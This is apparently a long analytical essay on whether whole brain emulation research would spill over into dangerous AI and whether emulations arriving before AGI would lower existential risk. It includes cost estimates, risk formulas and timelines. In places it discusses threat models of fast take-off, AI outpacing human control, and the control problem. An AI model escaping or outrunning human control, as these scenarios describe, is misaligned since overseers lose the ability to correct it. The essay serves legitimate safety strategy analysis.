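A commenter on the essay proposes working up to humans cautiously, from fruit flies to mice to small primates, and says that an emulated mouse would not become a superintelligence however long it ran. The author replies that the danger comes from AI developers, who could take the mouse model, or rebuild it with similar methods, and make its cortex many times larger. They could then train the enlarged network on whatever tasks they liked, as they would any other AI. A company with enough computing power for one human emulation could run a mouse cortex enlarged to roughly human size without knowing how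 the cortex works.

Nobody knows whether enlarging an emulated mouse cortex would produce anything intelligent. One participant in the discussion thinks that the cortex runs a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm, which would make enlarging it more promising. But size alone doesn't guarantee intelligence, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as heavy as ours. A mouse's cortex is also wired for an animal that finds its way by smell and whiskers, and that wiring might not work at a thousand times the size.

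The author answers by considering other animals. If an enlarged mouse cortex could not become dangerous, perhaps a small primate's could, or else a chimpanzee's, which a careful project would emulate last before trying a human. It is hard to believe that developers could do nothing with any of them. The animal tests that would make a human emulation safer would therefore also create things worth taking.

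The commenter suggests that a superintelligence developed from a chimpanzee would probably be much better aligned than one developed from a language model. That might be true of the chimpanzee as the project built it. But the author points out that other people could build on the same model and retrain it for their own purposes, and a company training it to write software would have no reason to preserve its attachments to other chimpanzees.

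### How machine learning would make the pieces more capable

An emulation project might do some of this retraining itself. Nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, so Zanichelli and colleagues suggest studying small animals whose neurons researchers can both map and record. They propose using these animals to train models that infer a neuron's function from its structure, which modellers could then apply to larger brains. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment showing that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength in one part of the mouse cortex. But according to the essay, strength is only one electrical property, and predicting how a neuron changes over minutes, hours and days would be much harder. The essay's prediction is that modellers will fill at least some of these gaps by adjusting the model until it performs well.

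Suppose biology supplies 60 of the 100 rules a model needs, and modellers train the other 40 until the model passes a memory test. If ten versions of each missing rule would pass, only one of the ten is the human version, and training settles on one at random, the chance of getting the human version of all 40 is one in 10⁴⁰, though the model would remember well in any case. Usefulness is much easier to measure than likeness to a human, so the essay predicts that training would make a model more capable quickly and more human slowly, if at all. It describes a hypothetical near-emulation that behaves like its original for 30 seconds and then becomes gradually more alien as its artificial learning rules take effect.

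Modellers could rule out many of the wrong versions by also training the model to imitate recordings of people. But language models imitate human writing very well without working as human minds do, which suggests that a brain model trained this way could also act like a person without working like one. The more gaps modellers fill with this training, the less reason there is to hope that an emulation would be trustworthy because it was a copy of a trustworthy person. Filling gaps this way would also show AI developers that they could get a better AI by combining a partial model of a brain with ordinary training.

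### A company that wants the pieces

At least one well-funded company, Flourish, is already looking for such pieces. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) covered its financing on 4 June. Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) puts the company's value at $2.5 billion and names Lux Capital, Catalio Capital and Alphabet's venture arm, GV, as the other investors. *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), from the Latvian news site bb.lv, adds that Bezos has doubled his stake to $100 million. The founders are Thomas Reardon, who used to run Meta's work on neural interfaces, and Rob Williams, a former vice-president of Amazon. Some of this coverage relies on the same *Wired* article, so the reports are not fully independent.

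Flourish wants to build a "synthetic AI brain" that runs on 50 watts or less and keeps learning after its initial training. According to *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, by the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, the company is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, the small repeating units of the cortex, and plans to transfer the mathematical principles it finds to silicon chips. It is also designing a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories, so that an AI could learn while in use. Flourish expects a full equivalent of the human brain to take seven to ten years but hopes to sell its first products soon. bb.lv reports that the company admits it has no results to show yet.

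This is good evidence that AI developers would use what emulation researchers discovered. Learning during use depends on something like the brain's update rules, which the essay describes as especially dangerous in the wrong hands, and Flourish does not need to reproduce anyone's character along with them. The essay mentions a second group, Astera Neuro, with a similar plan and funding. But the funding shows only that investors think brains have something useful to teach, not that they are right or that anyone can learn it with a microscope.

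Emulation research also looks less harmful if Flourish is going to discover the brain's learning rules anyway, because an emulation project that finds them a year later adds little to the danger. The essay's author accepts that a race to finish an emulation could be worthwhile if Flourish or a similar group had already found the dangerous algorithms but not yet built a dangerous AI. Until then, cheaper scanning or better models of neurons would help Flourish at least as much as they would help anyone trying to copy a person.

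### Secrecy, blind copying and emulations that cannot learn

The essay considers it implausible that such a large and long project could keep its discoveries secret until it had a complete emulation. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take between 1,500 and 4,000 workers at the peak. If 2,000 people worked on a secret project for ten years, and each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of leaking something important, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86 per cent. Most of the workers would know nothing worth leaking, and if only 100 of them knew the main results, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. But people also change jobs and take their skills with them. Even the news that something is possible can help competitors, because they no longer have to wonder whether their effort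 will be wasted.

Another plan is to copy the brain without understanding it. Wiley (2019), in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, reports that Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, discussed this at a workshop and concluded that emulation need not reveal much of use to AI researchers. On this view, emulation mainly requires reproducing how individual neurons behave, which a project could do without discovering the algorithms that make the whole brain intelligent.

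The essay replies that pure copying would work only with something like a scanner that recorded every atom and a computer able to simulate them all. Any realistic project would have to simplify and learn which details matter. A commenter who appears to be Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees and gives the example of the 1972 video game *Pong*. He says even the fastest modern computer could not run it in real time if it had to simulate every transistor in the original machine. Engineers who want to play it reproduce the game's logic instead.

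Even if Koene and Sandberg are right that the algorithms would stay hidden, a developer could still build the enlarged mouse cortex from accurate models of neurons and their connections, without a theory of intelligence. Anyone able to copy a whole human brain could presumably copy a piece of one. At the same workshop Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, wondered whether an emulation might gain some advantage by giving up part of its humanity. If so, the methods would be most useful to the people who cared least about making a faithful copy.

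A project could also leave out the update rules and model only the brain's fast electrical activity. It would then discover little about how people learn, so there would be less for others to take. The author argues that such a model could pass for its original only briefly and would not be an emulation in the sense that matters. The author guesses that a "one-minute-human" would be about as useful as the language models we already have.

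One commenter suggests making and linking many of these short-lived minds, so that each works briefly on a small part of a problem and passes its answer on. The author asks whether anybody would give this even a 20 per cent chance of saving the world within five years, and what it could do that existing AI could not.

A more general version of this reply answers people who think leaks hardly matter because AI companies are improving their systems quickly anyway. According to the author, the plan to rescue humanity with emulations assumes that an emulation could do something decisive that AI cannot yet do. Researchers would then have had to learn how to put that ability into a computer before they finished the emulation. If AI already had the ability, there would be nothing to leak, but the emulation would not help much either.

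This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that emulations will outthink AI, but less so for anyone who wants emulations for their motives. An emulated supervisor might be valuable because people could trust it, even if some AI systems were smarter. Research into what makes people trustworthy would also be of little interest to a company trying to reduce its electricity costs.

### Whether a connectome would help safety more

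Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, defends brain mapping by separating motives from ability in this way. He hopes researchers will be slow to reverse-engineer the cortex, because he thinks an AI that learned the way the cortex does would be dangerous. But he wants them to map whole brains soon. According to a review posted with the article, this is because a connectome should reveal much more about the brain's reward and motivation systems than about how it learns.

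The commenter who appears to be Byrnes argues, in his exchange with the essay's author, that mapping the whole mouse cortex would add little new about how it learns. Scientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and mapped a cubic millimetre of it, which would cover most of what a full map could show about learning if the cortex works in much the same way throughout. A connectome also records a single moment, so it would not show how the cortex changes as it learns.

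He describes the circuits behind innate drives, by contrast, as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. Researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome would show what each group connects to, though it would not explain the groups. Laboratories could use it to study the most important ones first. If they found the circuits responsible for compassion, developers might be able to give an AI something similar.

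Marblestone and Payne make a similar case in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They complain that the cubic-millimetre maps leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Developers currently shape a language model's behaviour by having people approve or reject its answers. Marblestone and Payne think knowledge of the brain's reward circuits could help developers design better goals for AI.

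The essay's author doubts that any of this would help alignment much, and thinks that publishing a mouse connectome would make it significantly easier for somebody to build an emulated mouse and enlarge its cortex. But the author is unsure how much a connectome alone would help AI developers, and is more confident that a project that achieved a true human emulation would have created something dangerous first. The commenter agrees with that last point, so their dispute about mapping brains gives no support to projects that aim to copy people.

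The author and the commenter also disagree about how much a delay to AGI is worth. The author hopes that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could hold AGI back for a long time, and would not shorten a 30-year pause by two years for an extra 0.1 per cent chance of solving alignment within a decade. The author says that safety researchers who sped up AI in the past often claimed to be making a good trade of this kind, and argues that even if some such trades are good, people who can't tell which ones should avoid them. The commenter replies that only a large benefit could justify speeding up AI, but that a large enough one would. He doubts that anyone can stop basic AI research everywhere, so he thinks somebody will eventually have to solve alignment. He adds that a human connectome might take until 2040 or 2050 even if work starts now.

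On the narrower question of mapping, Byrnes seems to have the better argument. A connectome leaves out the update rules, and the essay says that a brain model without them would be little more useful than a language model. Its best reply is that machine learning could supply the missing rules, which is possible but untested. Motives and ability are also not fully separate, since a drive such as curiosity presumably makes people better at learning. Researchers could reduce the risk by mapping the deep structures before most of the cortex, though they would lose some information about how the two work together.

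### The estimate of one day

Critics of the spill-over argument can also point to AI's history. According to the memo, few of the major advances in deep learning came from neuroscience. Temporal-difference learning, for example, lets a program improve its predictions as new information arrives. A famous 1997 study of dopamine found something similar in the brain, but the method was by then nearly a decade old, and its inventor had drawn on behavioural psychology and mathematics. Even the networks that first became good at recognising images, which are the strongest case for the brain's influence, relied from the start on a shortcut that real neurons do not use. The essay's author accepts that AI has gained little from neuroscience so far, but attributes this to neuroscience's own limited progress.

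The memo turns this history into a rough estimate of how much sooner AI would arrive if somebody spent $100 million on emulation:

days gained = 365 × F₁ × F₂

F₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and F₂ is the $100 million divided by one year's spending on the kinds of neuroscience that AI might use.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (F₁) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
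| $100 million as a share of yearly spending (F₂) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| AI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The number of years until AGI does not affect the result. If AGI were ten years away, neuroscience would account for 3 per cent of ten years' progress, or 0.3 years. The $100 million would be about 0.7 per cent of ten years' spending, so it would bring AGI forward by 0.7 per cent of 0.3 years, or again about 0.8 days. If AGI were 20 years away, neuroscience would contribute twice as much, but the $100 million would be half as large a share of the spending.

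The 3 per cent is a judgement based on several comparisons. Counting major innovations gives neuroscience about 20 per cent of the credit over the whole history of deep learning, 5 per cent over the past 15 years and almost none over the past five. Comparing research budgets suggests 2 per cent or less. The memo's most likely value is zero, and its average is 3 per cent. It also models neuroscience as having a 20 per cent chance per decade of making a discovery that speeds AI up by five years. This averages one year per decade, or 10 per cent, which the memo calls generous.

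According to a note added to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote most of the appendix that contains this estimate. The note adds that the ideas are the human author's, but that the appendices are less polished than the main text. The spending figures are inconsistent. The appendix puts the relevant kind of neuroscience at $2–4 billion a year in one place and $1–2 billion in another, while the main text gives only $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. The estimate would be a little over two days with $0.5 billion and less than half a day with $3 billion, so the inconsistency hardly affects the conclusion.

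The assumption that emulation research is typical of neuroscience matters far more. The essay says emulation research is not typical, because it would deliberately look for the mechanisms that make people intelligent. Suppose $100 million spent on such research had a 1 per cent chance of finding something that brought AGI forward by five years. The average effect would be 18 days, more than 20 times the memo's central figure. The memo's generous model implies a chance of about 0.14 per cent, and no evidence shows which number is closer to the truth.

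The estimate also covers only a small part of what a human emulation would cost. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring AGI forward by about 11 weeks. It would also be much more likely to reach the stage that the essay warns about. At the same rate, the $500 million that Flourish has raised would bring AGI forward by about four days, though its investors presumably hope for a much larger effect. If the company's hippocampus-like memory lets an AI learn during use better or more cheaply than ordinary methods, neuroscience's small past contribution to AI will be a poor guide to what emulation research might add.

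## Whether it is safer for emulations to come before other advanced AI

Even if a project produced a human emulation without helping AI developers along the way, someone could still build AGI afterwards. Bostrom discusses this in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*. An emulation would be a human mind on a faster computer, and there are probably more powerful ways to use the same hardware. A world that gets emulations first would therefore have to survive two dangerous changes, the arrival of emulations and then of AGI. If AGI came first, the world might have to survive only that change, because an AGI that turned out well could presumably help people deal with emulations later.

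Salamon similarly said that a world of emulations is "not a stable state", because emulated researchers would go on to build AGI unless research came to a lasting halt. But she added that the present isn't stable either. It could lead to extinction, totalitarianism, or an AI that rapidly improves itself, with or without anyone in control of it. She therefore considered whether a period of emulations would make a good outcome more likely, and thought it probably would.

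### Bostrom's considerations

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom had several reasons to expect AGI to be less dangerous if emulations already existed. Emulations would be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over everyone else. Emulated supervisors would be closer to the AI in ability than biological humans are, and if they were smarter than humans, they might be better at working out how to control it. The project that developed emulations first could also extend its lead, and might then build AGI without rivals hurrying it.

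Emulations might be easier to survive than AGI. One hope is that they would be predictable and have human values. Bostrom also considers whether they would bring a slower take-off, meaning a slower rise from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. They might need so much computing power that few could run at first, and they might be faster and more numerous than humans without being much cleverer. A slower take-off would give people more time to react, but it would also make it more likely that several rival powers had emulations at once, which Bostrom counts as a disadvantage.

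Progress might be sudden. According to a comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an earlier part of the same guide, technology usually improves in small steps because engineers have to invent each improvement, whereas emulation would be more like stealing a finished design. If an advanced civilisation had locked its nanotechnology in a vault near us, our lock-picking tools could improve for decades without giving us any of it, and then we would suddenly have it all. Emulated animals might give some warning, but an emulated worm couldn't do human jobs, so the economy could still change very abruptly when the first human emulation worked.

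Bostrom concludes that having emulations first probably lowers the risk from the first transition, but that it is unclear whether it lowers the total risk from both transitions.

### Early opinion at two institutes

Much of the early thinking about this came from the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom and Sandberg worked. In a mailing-list post, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, Sandberg (2011) summarised two or three years of discussion at both institutes. He wrote that most of their conclusions suggested a transition driven by uploading would be easier to survive than one driven by AI.

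He argued that to make AGI safe, designers would have to find a motivation that led to acceptable behaviour even in situations they hadn't imagined. Their organisation would have to want to use it, despite competition, and to program it correctly. If an AI improved itself faster than society could react, one badly chosen goal could direct most of the future. Emulations would be messy, expensive to run and slow to improve, so a single mind would be less likely to get far ahead of everyone else. Police and markets already keep unreliable humans working together, and he thought they could do the same for emulations.

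This compares the arrival of emulations with that of AGI. It leaves out the AGI that would come after the emulations, so someone could agree with all of it and still prefer AGI to come first.

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop on strategy later in 2011. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a LessWrong discussion of the workshop's report, quotes its conclusion that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The participants' most important tiebreaker was that a push would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which they thought would make a good outcome less likely. The report described the conclusion as only a current best guess and acknowledged many shortcomings in how opinions were gathered. So researchers at these institutes tended to hope that emulations would come first, but were reluctant to hurry them.

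### The risk of each order

Let *a* be the risk of existential catastrophe if AGI comes first. Let *e* be the risk from the arrival of emulations, and *b* the risk from AGI that remains for a world that has survived it. If emulations come first, humanity must get through both transitions, and the total risk is

1 − (1 − e)(1 − b)

Suppose *a* is 30 per cent and *e* is 10 per cent. These numbers, like all the inputs below except one from the 2011 workshop, are invented. If emulations did nothing to make AGI safer, *b* would also be 30 per cent and the total would be 37 per cent. Emulations first is the safer order only if *b* is below about 22 per cent, which means emulations would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk from AGI to offset the risk they add.

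The general condition is that *b* must be less than (a − e)/(1 − e), which gives these limits:

| Risk if AGI comes first (*a*) | Limit on *b* if *e* = 5% | Limit on *b* if *e* = 10% | Limit on *b* if *e* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 30% | 26% | 22% | 12.5% |
| 86% | 85% | 84% | 82.5% |

The 86 per cent comes from the 2011 workshop, whose report put humanity's chance of a "win" at roughly 14 per cent if AGI came first. The figure is an imperfect estimate of *a*, since a commenter wondered whether the participants had counted partial successes as wins. Anyone that pessimistic should favour emulations first even if emulations would make AGI only slightly safer. Someone who puts *a* at 10 per cent would need to be very confident that emulations were safe to favour the same order. This may partly explain why the idea appealed so much to people already very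 worried about AI.

### Which numbers people disagree about

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher replying to Sandberg on the mailing list, had reached the opposite conclusion. He thought designers could control what an AGI wanted, whereas nobody could control the motives of an unmodified human emulation. He would therefore put *a* lower and *e* higher than Sandberg did.

Sandberg feared AGI mostly because take-off might be very fast, although he thought a slow take-off much more likely. If a fast take-off had a 20 per cent chance of happening and a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a slow one carried a 15 per cent risk, the overall risk would be 30 per cent. If a society of emulations halved the chance of a fast take-off, the remaining risk from AGI, *b*, would be 22.5 per cent. With *e* at 10 per cent, the total would still be slightly over 30 per cent, so halving the chance of a fast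 take-off would not quite make it safer for emulations to come first.

Most of the arguments about wages, property and superorganisms concern *e*. Wong, who is almost certain that no emulation would take over the world, would put at least the takeover part of *e* near zero. Hanson is hopeful that humans could survive the era of emulations, but he says little about what would follow, so his optimism hardly bears on *b*.

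Two commenters in the *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* discussion disagree about *b*. One accepts that emulated safety researchers could spend thousands of subjective years on the problem, but notes that reckless AI developers could use emulations too. If both groups sped up equally, neither would gain on the other. The commenter thinks emulations would help only if careful researchers controlled most of them, which seems no more likely than solving the problem without emulations.

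The other commenter replies that safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, so careful researchers today would need far more people and computers than their rivals. In a race to build the first emulation, everyone would be attempting the same task, and a small lead might be enough. The winner would already be so powerful that it would have little reason to rush to build AGI. The first commenter answers that people might rush anyway out of "natural stupidity", and therefore wants researchers to develop enough theory beforehand to make a deliberate delay respectable.

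The reply is persuasive if one careful group gets far ahead, but if several rivals have emulations, each has a reason to build AGI before the others do. This makes a slow take-off less attractive. Suppose *b* is 5 per cent under a single leader and 30 per cent among rivals. With a 40 per cent chance of a single leader, *b* averages 20 per cent, and the total risk is 28 per cent if *e* is 10 per cent. A slower take-off might cut *e* to 7 per cent but also halve the chance of a single leader. The average *b* would then rise to 25 per cent, and the total risk to just over 30 per cent. The example assumes that the leader would not use its position to become a tyrant, a danger that *e* has to include.

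### What happens if the attempt fails

Nobody can simply choose for emulations to come first. People can fund research towards them, but it may lead to neuromorphic AI first. Let *s* be the probability of this, *n* the risk from neuromorphic AI, and *r* the total risk if emulations do come first. The risk of making the attempt is then

s × n + (1 − s) × r

Suppose the existential risk from emulations (*e*) is 10 per cent and the risk from the AGI that follows them (*b*) is 15 per cent. If the attempt to build emulations first succeeds, the combined risk (*r*) is 23.5 per cent, which is 6.5 percentage points lower than the 30 per cent risk of letting AGI come first. If the attempt fails and the resulting risk (*n*) is 40 per cent, the outcome is 10 points worse than letting AGI come first. With a 50 per cent chance of failure (*s*), the attempt carries an overall risk of about 32 per cent,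 so it would be better not to try. The attempt breaks even when the chance of failure is about 39 per cent.

People who fear spill-over from brain research think *s* is high. Koene and Sandberg suggested that researchers could copy a brain without learning much about how it thinks, which would make *s* lower. Salamon was less certain about this than about any other part of her argument. The same advances would bring both emulation and brain-like AI sooner, and she didn't know which they would speed up more.

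Bostrom expected *n* to be higher than *a*, but developers also understand today's leading AI systems poorly, so the difference may be small. If both were 30 per cent, the attempt could not raise the total risk in this model, whatever the value of *s*. With *s* at 50 per cent, the total would be about 27 per cent.

A pessimist about AGI also has less to lose if an attempt at emulation produces neuromorphic AI instead. Suppose the risk from AGI (*a*) is 86 per cent, the workshop's figure, and emulations would double the chance of surviving it from 14 to 28 per cent. If emulations themselves carried a 10 per cent risk (*e*), success would cut the total risk by about 11 percentage points. If neuromorphic AI carried a 90 per cent risk, failure would add only 4 points, so the attempt would be worth making unless the chance of failure (*s*) was above about 74 per cent.

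### Preferring an order and speeding up a technology

The calculation above is too generous to any real funder, because it assumes that the attempt leads either to emulations or to neuromorphic AI. A modest research programme would probably leave the order unchanged. Suppose that ordinary AGI would certainly come first without the programme, and that the programme has these possible results:

| Result | Probability | Risk of catastrophe |
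|---|---|---|
| Emulations come first | 6% | 23.5% |
| Neuromorphic AI comes first | 3% | 40% |
| Ordinary AGI still comes first | 91% | 30% |

The total risk is about 29.9 per cent, so the programme reduces it by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though success is twice as likely as a harmful failure. If the research also brought ordinary AGI forward a little, and the lost preparation time raised its risk from 30 to 30.1 per cent, the benefit would disappear. Small effects on timing can therefore determine whether the programme reduces risk at all, which helps explain why the workshop used timing as its tiebreaker.

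Someone who hopes emulations will come first can also try to slow AGI down. A reader of the workshop report asked whether its argument about time meant that people should not accelerate AGI either, and another participant said it did. Slowing AGI would give emulation more time to arrive first without any extra brain research, but it would also leave people exposed for longer to war, pandemics and other dangers. A commenter in the same discussion suggested favouring the parts of emulation research that contribute least to neuromorphic AI. Favouring those parts would lower *s*, if anyone could identify them.

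Better computer security and laws about copying could also make emulations safer without making them arrive sooner. If these measures cut *e* from 10 to 5 per cent, and *b* stayed at 15 per cent, the total risk with emulations first would fall from 23.5 to about 19 per cent. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that research on governing emulations could be important, but is not sure that accelerating them would be good. It thinks work on emulation could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI are very dangerous and the research makes emulations substantially more likely to arrive before them. The programme in the table does not make emulations substantially more likely to arrive first.

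Salamon mentions another order, in which people build a partly controlled AGI, use it to develop emulations, and then use the emulations to help build a more sophisticated AGI. This would add a third transition. If the partly controlled AGI carried a 5 per cent risk, and *e* and *b* were again 10 and 15 per cent, the total risk would be about 27 per cent, still below 30 per cent. This order would not require anyone to speed up brain research beforehand, but it assumes that people could control the first AGI well enough to stop there and wait for the emulations.

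*Superintelligence 27* lists the circumstances in which Bostrom thought promoting emulation made more sense. One is pessimism about whether humans could solve the control problem themselves, which corresponds to a high *a*. Another is being less worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition, or a world of several competing powers. A third is that emulations and AGI are likely to arrive at around the same time, presumably because promoting emulation could then change which came first. The last is a preference for superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

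The importance of delay also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom notes that people who care only about those alive now have a reason to want advanced technology quickly, because it might save those people from dying. About 60 million people, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population, die each year. If a good AGI could prevent all those deaths, bringing it forward by a year might be worth up to about three-quarters of a percentage point of extra risk to someone with this view. That is much more than the tenth of a point that cancelled the benefit of the research programme. The guide cautions, however, that once there is a reasonable chance of greatly extending people's lives by other means, people alive today would have much more to lose in a catastrophe. Even someone who cared only about them should then be careful about accepting more risk for speed.

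## Whether emulations could arrive in time to matter

Emulations can make AGI safer only if they exist before somebody builds it, or soon enough afterwards to affect what happens next. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that they probably could not arrive in time unless the world halted AI development for a long time.

### The cost of a map

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. Schons calculates that the cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human to bring the cost of a whole connectome to about $1 billion. Rodent neurons are large and heavily branched, and correcting the tracing of one still costs about $1,000.

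The price fell from $16,500 to $100 over nearly 40 years, halving about every five years. At that pace, it would take almost 70 more years to reach one cent. Schons expects much faster progress, partly because of Google's tracing tool. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is also trying to give each neuron its own combination of protein labels, so that software can match stray pieces by colour. If these methods make correction nearly automatic, Schons thinks a first mouse connectome might cost a few hundred million dollars. Multiplying by 1,000, and assuming today's equipment prices, he gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one.

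The largest human sample that anyone has mapped in this detail is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. Experts spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. Correcting a whole brain at that rate would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

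The memo is more optimistic about the cost of imaging. Electron microscopes would need about 190,000 machine-years to image a human brain, at a cost of around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy with faster optics might need only 16,000 machine-years and $4 billion. But the $4 billion figure is for a system that nobody has built, because the faster microscopes don't yet have the resolution to trace every neuron.

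Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that the total is probably under 5,000 even counting neighbouring fields.

### Why the update rules are the hardest part

Even a perfect map of the brain would not include the rules for how its neurons and synapses change over time. A neuron responds to incoming signals within milliseconds, and physiologists have tested equations for this response for decades. Its synapses also strengthen or weaken, briefly over seconds and more lastingly over minutes or hours, and they appear or vanish over days and weeks. Slower changes involve more molecular machinery and are less well understood.

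The slow changes are hard to study because the methods that show synapses in enough detail work only on dead tissue, so researchers cannot examine the same synapse that closely before and after it changes. Neurons in a dish are easier to measure repeatedly, but they may not behave as they would in a brain.

The memo proposes growing many neurons in dishes, stimulating each in a controlled way, and then preserving and examining it after a set time. Each measurement might cost $30 to $100, but nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need. If there are 1,000 types of neuron, testing each with ten patterns of input, under ten chemical conditions and at ten points in time, would take a million measurements and cost about $100 million. If the result also depends on ten possible earlier states and ten genetic variants, researchers would need 100 million measurements, which would cost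 $5–10 billion, possibly more than scanning the brain. So far nobody has tried to learn the full update rules for even one type of neuron.

Researchers could simulate the molecules in a synapse instead. Each measurement would currently cost between $20,000 and $2 million, but the simulation would show the whole course of a change, not only its end.

Most differences between people probably lie in how their neurons are wired, so researchers might have to work out the rules for how neurons behave only once. But a faithful copy of a particular person might still need further experiments on neurons with that person's genes.

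### Emulation dates and AGI dates

Schons optimistically guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both depend on first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, which he thinks would cost around $100 million. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. That puts human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the end of the century, and Sandberg's 2014 median estimate of 2064 is well within that range.

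Schons's dates are for emulating a generic human brain, and the memo's author thinks Schons also means a brain whose synapses never change. Copying a trusted researcher's brain would take even longer.

Forecasts for AGI vary even more. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In July, the forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, were 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

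The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If AGI arrives before 2100, its median expert expects it in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of prediction) in 2047. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

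If the early forecasts are right, AGI would arrive 15 to 20 years before Schons's optimistic date for emulations, but if the late ones are right, emulations could come first. The institute's median expert gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, with half of that probability before 2050, which implies a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050. Someone who accepted both this estimate and Schons's date would think emulations more likely than not to arrive first.

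That combines the slowest forecast for AGI with the most hopeful one for emulations. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An AI that fell short of the institute's definition of AGI could also be dangerous, and could do much of the work people want emulations for. Researchers tend to expect the first AGI will not be an emulation, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, and current evidence supports them.

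### What one emulation would cost to run

The memo's author estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 processors of the H100 class, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI. At $2 an hour each, the cost is

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

or about $350 million a year. An emulation running at human speed would do one hour of work for $40,000. At five times human speed it would do five, at $8,000 each. A senior professional might cost $200 an hour, so the emulation would be 40 to 200 times as expensive.

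The memo's author made these rough estimates with help from Claude, and the number of chips could be half or double the central figure. Schons also estimates 20,000 chips, but for the simplest model neurons, whereas the memo's author assumes detailed neurons and then applies several savings. Both drew on the same survey, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

A simpler model of the neuron would leave the number of chips almost unchanged. It needs roughly a hundredth of the computation of a detailed one, but the number of chips depends on the memory needed to store some 170 trillion synapses. The simpler model might let the emulation run faster, but to match the professional's price on the same chips, the emulation would have to run at 200 times human speed. The detailed model updates the brain every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, which at that speed leaves half a microsecond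 per update. A message takes about a microsecond to travel between chips and back, so the emulation could reach that speed only if the simpler model also worked with fewer updates.

Using less memory per synapse would help more. At one byte each, the synapses would fit on about 2,100 chips, which would cost $4,250 an hour. Even at five times human speed, the emulation would cost about four times as much as the professional. The memo also estimates that describing a synapse takes around 100 bits, or 12 bytes, so a one-byte version would discard most of what the scan had recorded.

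Five times human speed may be optimistic. By the memo's figures, an emulation has to move about 11 petabytes of synapse data per second to run at human speed, and so about 55 to run five times as fast. Because the data is scattered, 20,000 chips could move only about 6 to 18 petabytes per second. Discarding weak synapses and storing the rest less precisely would reduce the amount of data to move.

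Developers might save far more by training an ordinary neural network to behave as the emulation does. Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computation needed to match the brain's cognitive work, cited in the memo, is about a thousandth of what the emulation would use. If the cost fell in proportion, it would be $40 an hour. But such a network would only be a simulation. According to the memo, it could learn to imitate the next few seconds fairly cheaply. Learning how a person's beliefs change over ten years might require running the full emulation for ten years of its own time. Even at five times human speed, that would take two years and cost $700 million.

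The $40,000 is also a 2026 price, and emulations may not exist until 2048. If the price of computing and memory halved every two years, an emulation would cost about $20 an hour by then, less than the professional. The memo's cost argument is therefore strong for emulations that arrive within a few years and much weaker for those that arrive on Schons's schedule. But other AI would also get cheaper, so emulations would still struggle to compete with any AI that could do the same work.

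There would also be few early emulations. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Together they could run about 5,000 emulations, and 1 per cent of them could run 50. A population that small could advise a government or help a laboratory, but could not push wages down or staff a police state.

### A year of laboratory work after AGI

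AGI might speed up brain research enormously, so emulations could still arrive soon after it. According to the memo, even a superintelligence would need months for each of three steps, because tissue has to grow, soak and pass under a microscope.

| Step | Time after AGI |
|---|---|
| Working out the update rules | 3–12 months |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months |
| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months |

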